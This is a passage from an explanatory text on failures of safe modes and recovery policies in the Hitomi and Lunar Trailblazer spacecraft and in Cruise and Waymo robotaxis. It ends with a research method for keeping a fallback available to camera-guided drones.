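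The software calculated the attitude from gyroscopes and a *star tracker*, a camera that finds the attitude directly from the positions of stars. The gyroscopes measured how fast the craft was turning, and the software added up their readings to get the angle. A gyroscope that always reads slightly too high or too low makes this angle drift. The software needed the star tracker to estimate this constant error, called the bias, so that it could subtract it.

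Early on 26 March, Hitomi turned to a new target. The Earth then blocked the star tracker's view. When the tracker resumed at about 04:10 Japanese time, the software restarted its bias estimate. The designers had designed the restarted estimate to react strongly to the first readings, because a quick result left more time for observation. It therefore jumped after every such turn, until further star readings brought it down. This time the tracker lost its stars almost at once, probably because too few bright ones were in view, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour although the craft was not rotating.

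The tracker was working again by about 04:14, but the software discarded star readings that differed from its own calculated attitude by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, an error of one degree builds up in 2 minutes and 46 seconds. The interruption had lasted about four minutes, so the software rejected every correct reading from then on. The rule made sense as long as the bias estimate was right. The designers had reasoned that star trackers produce occasional false readings, that the gyroscopes are fairly accurate by themselves, and that people on the ground could deal with the exceptions.

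The software tried to cancel the phantom rotation, which set the craft actually rotating at about 22 degrees an hour. A Sun sensor on board could have exposed the mistake, but the alarm for a wrong Sun angle did not use it. The sensor was accurate over only 20 degrees, while normal observation allowed the craft to point up to 30 degrees off, and the project wanted to avoid unnecessary interruptions. The alarm used the calculated attitude instead, which was wrong. Designers had also discussed an automatic alarm for long periods without star updates, but they left that monitoring to the ground team, and the operators never properly received the instructions for it.

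Hitomi turned with *reaction wheels*, heavy wheels that turn the craft one way by spinning faster the other way. The wheels store angular momentum, which electromagnets normally drain by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. Because Hitomi's attitude was wrong, the electromagnets did not work properly and the momentum built up. At the last contact, around 10:00, the solar panels had turned far from the Sun and the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, against a limit of 120.

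JAXA points out that Hitomi also had a safe hold that used the wheels. An alarm based on a Sun sensor with a wider view could have started it hours earlier. That safe hold would have switched to the backup computer and reset the false bias, and the electromagnets could then have reduced the momentum stored in the wheels. But when the stored momentum triggered the alarm, the spacecraft was designed to move on almost immediately to a safe hold that used thrusters.

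### How the wrong thruster settings reached Hitomi

JAXA had no telemetry from this last phase and reconstructed it by simulation. The momentum passed the limit between about 10:06 and 10:10, and the thruster safe hold began. It was meant to stop any fast rotation, search for the Sun, turn the panels towards it and wait. Hitomi had little rotation to stop, because it was turning at a rate of one revolution every 16 hours.

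Four weeks earlier, however, the operators had changed the thruster settings because Hitomi's mass distribution had shifted when it extended a long boom carrying some of its instruments after launch. On 25 February, JAXA and a support company decided to adjust the settings to the thrusters' measured performance as well. The pre-launch plan did not include this task, and the two sides did not share the details of which numbers would change.

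The work needed two programs. The first calculated how long each thruster should fire for a requested push about each axis, and some of its results were negative. The second, which produced the file for the spacecraft, accepted only positive numbers, so somebody had to remove the minus signs by hand. The operator had used both programs before but had never done this job, and did not know the minus signs had to be removed. Both programs were development tools for experts who already knew them, and JAXA had provided no manual or training.

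A simulator was available to check the result. One operator orally asked another to run it but did not make clear that the new thruster settings needed verification, and nobody verified them. The company was busy that day, partly because of the unplanned task. JAXA did not check whether anyone had verified the settings, and on 28 February an operator sent the file to Hitomi on JAXA's instructions.

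The missing conversion did more than weaken the thrusters. JAXA explains the effect with simplified numbers, for a request to push in the negative direction about the z-axis:

| Thruster | Correct firing time | With the signs left in | After the fuel-saving step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The fuel-saving step subtracts the smallest of the four times from all of them, so that thrusters do not burn fuel working against each other. When the smallest time is −100, this adds 100 to each, which gives exactly the command for a push in the *positive* direction. Whatever turn the software commanded, the thrusters pushed the craft in the positive direction about all three axes, so a command to slow the spin made it faster.

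JAXA calculated that Hitomi's solar panels would break off if it was spinning about its z-axis at 150 degrees a second, and its boom at 125. JAXA dates the break-up to about 10:37, half an hour after the safe hold began, and it left eleven pieces in orbit. Telescopes later recorded the main body turning once every 5.2 seconds. JAXA gave up the recovery attempt on 28 April. Hitomi's safe state was sound, but the recovery policy drove the spacecraft away from it, and would have done so whatever had triggered the thrusters.

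### Lunar Trailblazer's panels

Lunar Trailblazer was a $72 million probe meant to map water on the Moon. Caltech led the mission, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory managed it, and Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft. It launched on 26 February 2025, and the ground team lost its signal the next day. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) became public after the broadcaster NPR requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

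Each solar panel turned on a motorised joint. Whether a positive angle means clockwise or anticlockwise depends on whether engineers draw the joint's axis pointing into the craft or out of it. The document describing the joints correctly defined positive as clockwise, but the engineers had drawn the axes the other way round in the pointing commands. This gave the wrong sign to a fixed number that the safe mode used to aim the panels. If the right command is +90 degrees, a sign error makes it −90, and the panel faces the opposite way. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) reports that the panels pointed 180 degrees away from the Sun.

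The ground team discovered the error while the craft was still in contact and turned the panels around. But they did not change the value in permanent memory, so every reset restored the wrong one, and other faults kept causing resets. A routine that protected the power system against over-voltage had its threshold set too low, and it responded four times to over-voltages that had not occurred. A specialist had worked out the right threshold before launch, but the correction was never made in the software.

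The same routine was supposed to stop the safe-mode commands before issuing its own. Its stop command did not work with the flight software, so the two sets of instructions for the panels conflicted, and the computer rebooted.

The team prepared commands that would have turned the panels to the Sun and corrected both the safe mode and the voltage threshold. For four hours they could detect the craft's radio signal, but the radio had restarted in the wrong configuration and could not accept commands. After a third reset it restarted correctly, but it lost power less than five minutes later because the battery was almost empty.

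NASA's board concluded that the team could have recovered from any one of these faults, given enough time. The safe mode drained the battery, which left the team too little time. Goddard's first condition also failed, because the false alarms and the resets that followed kept returning the craft to the attitude in which it could not survive.

*Lunar Trailblazer Spacecraft Tracking and Mission Recovery Attempt* (Ehlmann, Bellerose et al., 2026) describes how the team used telescopes and radar to measure the spacecraft's spin and work out when sunlight might reach its solar panels again. The team listened for a signal until 6 July 2025. By then the spacecraft had left the Earth–Moon system for an orbit around the Sun.

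### Which tests would have exposed the faults

Lewis's model lacked an effect, Hitomi's thruster table had wrong signs, and Lunar Trailblazer's software used the wrong convention for the panel axes. Exposing each error would have taken a different kind of test.

A better simulation of Lewis would have revealed the problem with its safe mode, as the one run after the accident showed, but only if someone had thought to include uneven thrusters. Under Goddard's current rules, engineers should requalify inherited equipment whenever they use it in a new environment or a new way. Lewis's engineers would have had to ask why TOMS was stable and whether the same reasons applied to Lewis, which pointed a different axis towards the Sun.

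Hitomi's operators already had a simulator, and running the new settings on it should have shown the craft spinning faster, as JAXA's later simulations did. The thruster safe hold might have worked before 28 February, so a test from before that date could not show that it would work afterwards. Under JAXA's new rule, operators should send only settings that were verified before launch or have been tested on a simulator or something comparable.

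A simulation could easily have missed Lunar Trailblazer's error. If it had used the same axis definition as the pointing commands, the simulated panels would have faced the Sun. The reliable check was to run the final flight software with the real panels and see which way they turned. NASA's board found that this test was on the list of tests the project was not supposed to drop, but that Lockheed Martin never ran it with the final software.

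The company did run a smaller test, which confirmed that the motors turned clockwise for a positive angle. Someone noted that the two panels rotated in opposite directions, but the engineers closed the query by remarking that the software allowed for this. Shortly before shipping, they loaded a new safe-mode configuration because a late trajectory change would prevent the star tracker from finding its stars. They ran a shortened test of it, but by then they could no longer move the panels.

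Goddard's rules recommend an independent observer for tests of this kind, because people easily confuse signs when converting between frames of reference. They also recommend a way to reverse a sign by command after launch, although on Lunar Trailblazer such a command would still have needed a working radio.

The wrong axis definition came with the design and is also in the software for Janus, an earlier Lockheed Martin spacecraft that was meant to fly first and reduce the risk for Lunar Trailblazer. NASA cancelled Janus and put it into storage. The board recommends correcting the definition and running the full panel test if anyone takes the spacecraft out of storage.

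### Staffing and reviews

Investigators in all three cases also blamed poor organisation of the work. These failings explain why nobody caught the technical errors and why the ground teams could not make up for them in time.

At TRW, most of the Lewis project moved from Virginia to California in 1995, but the attitude-control team stayed behind, away from the company's specialists. The safe mode never had an independent review, which would probably have found the flaw. The project went through four programme managers in 14 months. At JAXA, the Hitomi project manager was also responsible for the scientific results, and the requirements for the attitude system covered observation quality in detail but safety only thinly. The star tracker had dropped out repeatedly since launch, but the operators continued manoeuvres before solving the problem. JAXA has since decided to give project management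 and scientific leadership to different people.

Lockheed Martin went two years without a chief engineer on Lunar Trailblazer. After launch, some people worked shifts of more than 24 hours, and when the faults began, nobody was clearly in charge of the response. Lunar Trailblazer was a NASA class D mission, for which the agency accepts more risk in return for lower cost. Scott Hubbard, a former director of NASA's Ames Research Center, told NPR that the class was meant to risk less precise science, not total failure.

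The investigators examined only failed missions, so their findings cannot show how often short budgets and tired crews do no harm. The Lewis board still endorsed "faster, better, cheaper". But staffing is directly linked to loss in these cases, because a safe mode only gives people time to act. Ground stations in Spain and Australia recorded Hitomi's wrong attitude on three passes, the first more than four hours before the thrusters fired. The operators had planned to use overseas passes after the manoeuvre only to measure the craft's distance.

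Lewis's managers had relied on the safe mode when they decided how many people to employ. They reasoned that a spacecraft that could stay safe for 72 hours without help did not need ground staff round the clock, even in its first month, so they employed only one shift. The main evidence for the 72 hours was the simulation that left out uneven thrusters. NASA's managers learned of the single shift only after the loss.

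## Robotaxis that treated stopping or pulling over as safe

A robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel, also relies on distant people when something goes wrong. If its software cannot work out how to continue, the car stops and asks a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and sends back advice. Stopping a car is much easier than keeping a spacecraft pointed at the Sun, but whether the stop is safe depends on where other people on the street are and where they need to go. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped and then drove off with a pedestrian underneath it. In 2025, Waymo robotaxis in the same city stood at dark traffic lights waiting for advice, and one stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance.

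### What "minimal risk" promises

SAE J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International, defines much of the vocabulary of automated driving, including the term *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped state that a car enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest available, and that J3016 expressly excludes safety from its scope.

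The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that the definition of "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard that a stop has to meet. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which would be weaker and still set no minimum standard. What counts as a minimal risk condition affects how regulators classify a car. Under J3016, a level 4 car can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car depends on a person who is ready to take over. Smith writes that level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that waits for remote advice in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop.

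The definition also mentions only the risk of a crash, so it does not cover a person already under the car or an ambulance that cannot get past.

### Cruise: pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

Cruise was the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars, carrying no passengers, drove through a junction beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian had stepped onto the crossing ahead against her signal. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

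Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to investigate. Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's computer commands braking and steering |
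| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

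After a collision, the software could make an emergency stop, which leaves the car where it is, or pull over to the outermost lane. It had classed this collision as a side impact, so it pulled over. Pulling over makes sense after a knock from another vehicle, when the main danger is that a stationary car will cause a second crash. But here a person was under the wheels, so the car should have stayed where it was.

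The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept it from recognizing this. According to Cruise, Exponent believes that the map error contributed to the movement and that the main cause was the car's misclassification of the collision. Koopman accepts that the map error played a part but adds that such errors are inevitable, so a system that moves a car after a collision has to tolerate them.

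The mistake resembles Hitomi's false estimate of its own rotation, because in both cases the software's response would have suited a different situation. The fault was in the recovery policy, which took the car out of a stop that was better than anything it could have reached by moving. The size of the safe set was not the problem, since starting the pull-over earlier would not have helped the pedestrian.

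### What the sensors had recorded

The car's sensors had recorded a good deal of evidence that it had hit a person. The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, and one of its cameras had captured the Nissan hitting her. The software last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It then lost track of her, partly because the car's own body hid her from the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The program that diagnosed the collision relied on tracking data from just before the impact, and those data were poor.

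A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. The car had braked because something was in the road ahead, and the braking software treated any such obstacle as a possible person. The software that controlled the pull-over did not, although pulling over was less urgent than braking.

A much simpler check limited the harm. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the left front wheel spun at a speed equivalent to perhaps 20 mph, although the car never exceeded 7.7 mph. A program compared the wheel's actual and expected behaviour, determined that the car could no longer move accurately, and put it into a degraded mode in which it slowed to a stop. Without this runtime monitor, the manoeuvre might have continued for 100 feet (30 metres). The check needed no information about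 the pedestrian, but it came late. The mode changed two seconds after the wheel spin, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

Cruise's remote assistants could not have prevented the dragging. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had started pulling over a twentieth of a second after stopping, before they could see the scene.

### Koopman's dispute with the company's account

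Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian after the Nissan launched her into its path. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. The braking formula from the snow example gives a similar answer. At 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), a car on a dry road with μ = 0.8 needs 4.3 metres to stop. She was 6.6 metres away, which left the system about 0.27 seconds to respond, but the car's computer took about twice as long to command the brakes.

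Exponent points out that a human driver could not have reacted that fast either. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, from a highly capable robot to an ordinary human driver to an immature robot, depending on which part of the accident it is discussing. The two agree about the movement after the stop, where Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on.

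Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as evidence of a *functional insufficiency*, meaning a design that works as intended but cannot handle a situation it encounters. Cruise employees had called the demand that a car track a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman responds that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not replace methodical safety engineering. He recommends that after a collision, a car stay still until its software has established where every nearby person is, including anyone under the car, and that it wait briefly for a remote assistant.

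Koopman also offers a conjecture about why the car pulled over so hastily. In the months before the accident, Cruise had faced heavy criticism because its stranded cars blocked traffic, sometimes in long lines, and that pressure might well have led designers to write software that clears the lane at once. Neither investigation covered safety engineering practice. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports give the most favourable picture possible, since Cruise commissioned them while it was trying to regain regulators' trust.

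California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, in part because the company had not told the department about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November and changed their software.

### Waymo: cars waiting for an answer at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software follows the rule for human drivers and treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every car stops and then crosses in turn. Sometimes, however, the software asks a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe, and the car stays stopped until it receives a reply.

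This normally takes little time. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars handled the dark signals without notable difficulty for the first hours after noon. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. Waymo had been returning some cars to their depot since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5.55 p.m. it suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall its cars.

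Waymo had 829 cars driving in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo warns that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so there was fewer than one long stop at a dark signal for every four crossings, even if all the stops happened at dark signals.

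According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city identified 42 reported robotaxi incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a burning building. Waymo cars delayed public transport in seven incidents, in one case by 41 minutes.

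Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually called Waymo's chief executive. In June 2025, five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, had also brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

The city cautions that its staff kept these records to run emergency services, not to assess robotaxis. The records probably omit many incidents, and they do not always distinguish the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout. The backlog at 5 p.m. does not explain every incident. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, had to move a Waymo car out of the way.

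### A queue with invented numbers

Stopping for thirty seconds at a dark junction is a sensible safe state, but its safety depends on somebody answering the car's request. A test with one car could not show what happens when hundreds of cars need an answer at once. The numbers in the following illustration are all invented.

Suppose that 800 cars share ten remote assistants, who take 30 seconds over each request and can therefore answer m = 20 a minute. Each car drives for T minutes on average before it needs an answer, then stands still for W minutes until it gets one. A fleet of N cars thus sends N/(T + W) requests a minute. When the assistants are always busy, this number has to equal m, because a car cannot send its next request before it has an answer to the last. Therefore

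W = N/m − T.

With these figures, N/m is 40 minutes. If the cars drive for much more than 40 minutes between requests, the assistants have spare time and a car hardly waits. Below 40 minutes, the stops quickly become long.

| Driving time between requests | Length of each stop | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | about half a minute | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 200 |
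| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 600 |

If requests increase from one per hour of driving to one per half-hour, the number of stationary cars rises from 7 to 200. The queue also builds up quickly. If requests suddenly increase from one per hour of driving to one every 20 minutes, about 160 cars are stationary after ten minutes, and the number continues to rise toward 400.

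Designers who calculate the risk for one car at a time miss this because they treat the assistants' response time as fixed. It is nearly fixed on ordinary days, when cars run into trouble at different times for unrelated reasons, but a blackout causes trouble for all of them at once. The safe set and the recovery policy worked, and the cars reached the resting condition their designers intended, but that state had become unsafe, as it did for the drone whose launch boat drifted away.

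The formula leaves out some effects that make matters worse. Assistants may need longer for each request when a junction is full of confused drivers. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car might receive its answer and still be unable to move. He also suspects that some companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can add to the delays caused by the staff shortage. Writing before Waymo had explained the stops, he also raised the possibility that the blackout had cut the cars' wireless connections.

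The hotline was a second shared resource with the same weakness. Dispatchers called it about stopped cars when Waymo's staff had the least capacity to answer. Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspension stops new trips, but it does not move a car already waiting at a junction, and cars returning to a depot still have to cross junctions where the signals are dark.

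### Waymo's explanation and its changes

Waymo explained in a 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. The requests had worked during smaller outages, and Waymo was now adapting them to its current scale. The rule was thus sound for the early fleet, but Waymo had not revised it as the fleet grew.

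According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had also delayed suspending service because the utility's forecasts of when power would return were too optimistic and because its usual procedure was to let passengers finish their trips. Waymo also disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, so outsiders cannot do a calculation like the one above with real numbers.

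By the end of January, Waymo staff could mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests at dark signals. Waymo had also added an internal alert that warns staff when such requests suddenly increase, so they can act sooner.

In the illustration, the first change lengthens T. If the cars sent half as many requests, T would rise from 20 minutes to 40 and the queue would almost disappear. Doubling the number of assistants would have the same effect on the queue. The alert helps because the backlog takes time to build up, so a company that withdraws cars from the streets in the first few minutes reduces N before hundreds are stuck. If the fleet instead doubled to 1,600 cars with the same ten assistants, N/m would rise to 80 minutes, and each car would wait 20 minutes even on an ordinary day with one request per hour of driving. San Francisco has asked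 regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's fleet and change as it expands.

Both changes depend on the next surge resembling the last. Someone has to recognise the blackout and mark the right area, the mobile network has to deliver the information, and the requests have to be about dark signals. An earthquake could put rubble, broken water mains and improvised diversions in front of the cars, and a blackout label would not help with any of these.

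Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' problems during the blackout did not appear to come from a software fault, and he called the event an "operational management failure". That description fits the late suspension and the unanswered hotline. The stops themselves are harder to classify, because the safety argument for them depends on both the software's rule about waiting and the number of staff who answer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* that the event was not unusual, since California often loses power.

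### Blocked emergency crews and the opposite mistake

Other cities had similar trouble in 2026. Carrier Management (2026) mentions local reports that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in late May. In March, Senator Edward Markey had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to investigate remote assistance. Markey (2026) found that the companies' policies and requirements for assistants varied widely. In June, EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported on state rules that will require operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan.

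On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) told the developers of driverless cars in a letter that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, the term Koopman had used for the Cruise accident, and denied that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It named no company and set no technical standard, but summoned the developers to meetings by the end of the month and threatened enforcement.

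A developer could respond by making cars readier to move, but they may then move when they should stay stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on before the lights were off. Waymo's description of the defect also mentions features it had designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall's software update had failed, because most of the reported violations had happened after Waymo installed it.

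Stopping and continuing are both more dangerous on fast roads. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, and one that keeps going may reach something it cannot drive through. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) describes cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop, even when the software had detected that the water might be too deep. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) describes cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In some cases the software had not recognised the zone, and in others it had wrongly given priority to avoiding another hazard and treated the zone as an open route.

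The problem continued after the July recall. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an NHTSA notice that lists at least eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The company halted freeway driving nationwide, a fallback that does not depend on the car's decisions. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy.

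On 19 November, Waymo filed one recall for the closed lanes and another for junctions where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and puts the number of cars at 4,488, the whole fleet. Cruise's software had also lost track of a person who was still there. In both cases the car needed a rule to stay stopped for a while after losing track of someone, because a person who disappears from the sensors is usually still nearby.

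### Whether stopping is still the lower risk

Waymo's defence of its caution has some merit. The company tells its cars to wait when the software is unsure that it can enter a junction safely, because a mistake there could kill someone. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes this as a difficult choice between caution and keeping traffic moving. At the March hearing, a Waymo representative said that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers. This is the company's own figure, and it counts only crashes, so it excludes the 40 minutes that the ambulance lost. It is still a reason to keep the blackout in proportion, since one bad evening does not outweigh a large reduction in injuries over a year.

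For one car and a short wait, stopping is very probably the better choice, but its advantage shrinks as the wait gets longer. A car that waits thirty minutes avoids the same risky crossing as one that waits thirty seconds, but it obstructs the street sixty times as long, and other stopped cars may already have blocked the way around it. The benefit of waiting also depends heavily on how often the assistants' answers prevent a mistake. If they almost always confirm what the software had already planned, waiting adds little safety. Waymo concedes that, without an expert review of each stop, it cannot always tell whether the car needed the help it received.

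One possible compromise is to limit the wait. A car that has had no answer after, say, a minute could cross as at any four-way stop, or leave the junction and park at the kerb. This would cap the obstruction, but it would also send cars across without confirmation on the evenings when junctions are most chaotic. Parking also requires the car to move, and the Cruise accident showed that this can cause serious harm when the software is wrong about what lies around or beneath the car. The rule must therefore depend on why the car stopped. After any contact with an unidentified object, the car should stay put until a person has looked, but it has much less reason to remain in the lane at a dark signal if it has touched nothing.

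For the first situation, Koopman advises waiting briefly for a remote assistant, but this relies on the same people who could not keep up during the blackout. Collisions are normally rare enough for this to work. In an earthquake, a request from a car with someone trapped under it could queue behind requests from hundreds of cars at dark signals, unless the company puts it first. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it was creating a triage system for operational problems. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that a company can handle the earthquake case. He has also proposed that city officials take part in mock disaster drills at Waymo's test sites.

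## Keeping a fallback possible when perception fails

The Cruise car lost track of a pedestrian and then began a manoeuvre that was safe only if nobody was under it. A safer design would have a fallback that still works when perception fails. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that keeps such a fallback available at all times. It is designed for machines that use a neural network to work out their position from camera images. These networks can fail badly on *out-of-distribution* images, which are unlike the ones they were trained on.

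Sinha and colleagues open with the example of a delivery drone that navigates a city by camera. If its vision fails, the obvious response is to land at once, which is dangerous if there is a busy road or a tree below. They point out that earlier work typically assumed either that errors in the estimated state stay within known limits or that a safe fallback is always available. Both assumptions are false for a drone that loses its vision above a road.

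### Two plans with the same first step

In *model predictive control* (MPC), a computer uses the transition model to compare sequences of actions over the next few seconds, starting from the current state, and picks the best sequence that satisfies the constraints. It carries out only the first action, then measures the state again and replans. A *robust* version accepts a plan only if it satisfies the constraints for every disturbance within a given bound.

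Sinha and colleagues' controller makes two plans at every step. The nominal plan pursues the task and may use the camera. The fallback plan may use only measurements that don't depend on the camera, such as speed and tilt from internal sensors, and must end in a *recovery set*, a set of states where the machine can stay safe without vision. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a set because it no longer needs an obstacle detector to avoid a mid-air collision.

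Let E be the set of position errors that the designers regard as normal for the camera. The controller accepts an action only if three conditions hold:

- The fallback plan stays in the constraint set for every error in E and every disturbance within the bound.
- The fallback plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps.
- Both plans begin with the same action.

Because of the third condition, the drone's next action is also the first step of a fallback. If its vision fails a moment later, the drone continues with the second step.

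The proof is by induction. Suppose the drone has a valid fallback plan now. One step later, the rest of that plan is still valid, and the controller can append a step of the recovery policy, which keeps the drone in the recovery set. An acceptable action therefore exists at every step, and the controller avoids the infeasibility that trapped the car on snow. The theorem requires an acceptable action at the start and an error that stays within E until the alarm. The designers have to choose E. A large E makes the drone fly more cautiously, since the fallback must allow for larger errors, and a small E makes the alarm go off more often.

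Sinha and colleagues tested the planning method on a simulated drone in light wind. The drone's camera located it to within 5 centimetres until vision failed, then returned random positions up to 10 metres from the origin along each axis. In the first test, the drone was coming in to land, and the fallback was to climb away. When vision failed after 1.5 seconds, a controller without a fallback crashed, while the new one broke off the landing. In the second test, the drone had to cross a two-metre road without landing on it. It slowed down while it could still land on the near side, and crossed once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. Another controller, which looked for a landing place only after vision failed, landed on the road. In both tests, the controller received a signal from the simulation at the exact moment vision failed.

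### Calibrating the alarm with conformal prediction

A real drone cannot measure its camera's error, because that would require knowing its true position. It can instead compute an *anomaly score*, which tends to be high when an image is unusual, and its designers must decide how high a score triggers the alarm.

*Conformal prediction* sets this threshold from past cases, without assuming a particular distribution of scores. Suppose engineers have recorded nine runs in which vision failed, with scores at the moment of failure of 12, 15, 18, 21, 22, 25, 30, 34 and 41 (invented numbers), and are willing to miss one failure in five. If the next failure arises under the same conditions as these nine, its score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest among the ten. The probability that it ranks lowest or second lowest, and so falls below 15, is 2/10. An alarm that goes off for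 every score above 15 therefore misses 20 per cent of failures on average.

Sinha and colleagues bound the monitor's miss rate at δ + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of recorded failures, δ is the accepted miss rate, and the second term covers rounding. With nine recorded failures, the bound cannot be lower than 10 per cent. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1 per cent takes at least 99 recorded failures, and with fewer the monitor can do so only by sounding the alarm all the time.

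Successive images from one run resemble each other, which would normally make the calculation invalid. The method avoids this by using only one score from each run, taken when the error first leaves E. After that, the fallback should be running anyway.

The guarantee holds even if the anomaly score is useless, but the machine then does little useful work. If the score were unrelated to the quality of vision, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of failures would also flag about 80 per cent of ordinary images.

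What the guarantee does need is that new failures resemble the recorded ones. If they differ, the bound grows by the total variation between the two kinds of failure, so a difference of 0.3 turns a miss rate of 10 per cent into one of up to 40. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term has no tight bound without further assumptions. It is zero if the environment stays the same and engineers have collected the calibration runs with the same controller, using a supervisor that knows the true position. For an aircraft that learned on American runways and is to operate in Europe, they suggest a few calibration runs there first. (The same method can bound the errors of a learned world model, under a similar assumption.)

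The promise is also an average over all failures. If snow caused a tenth of them, a monitor that missed all of those and caught the rest would meet a 10 per cent limit on missed failures, but it would give an aircraft at a snowy airport no protection.

### A taxiing aircraft in bad weather

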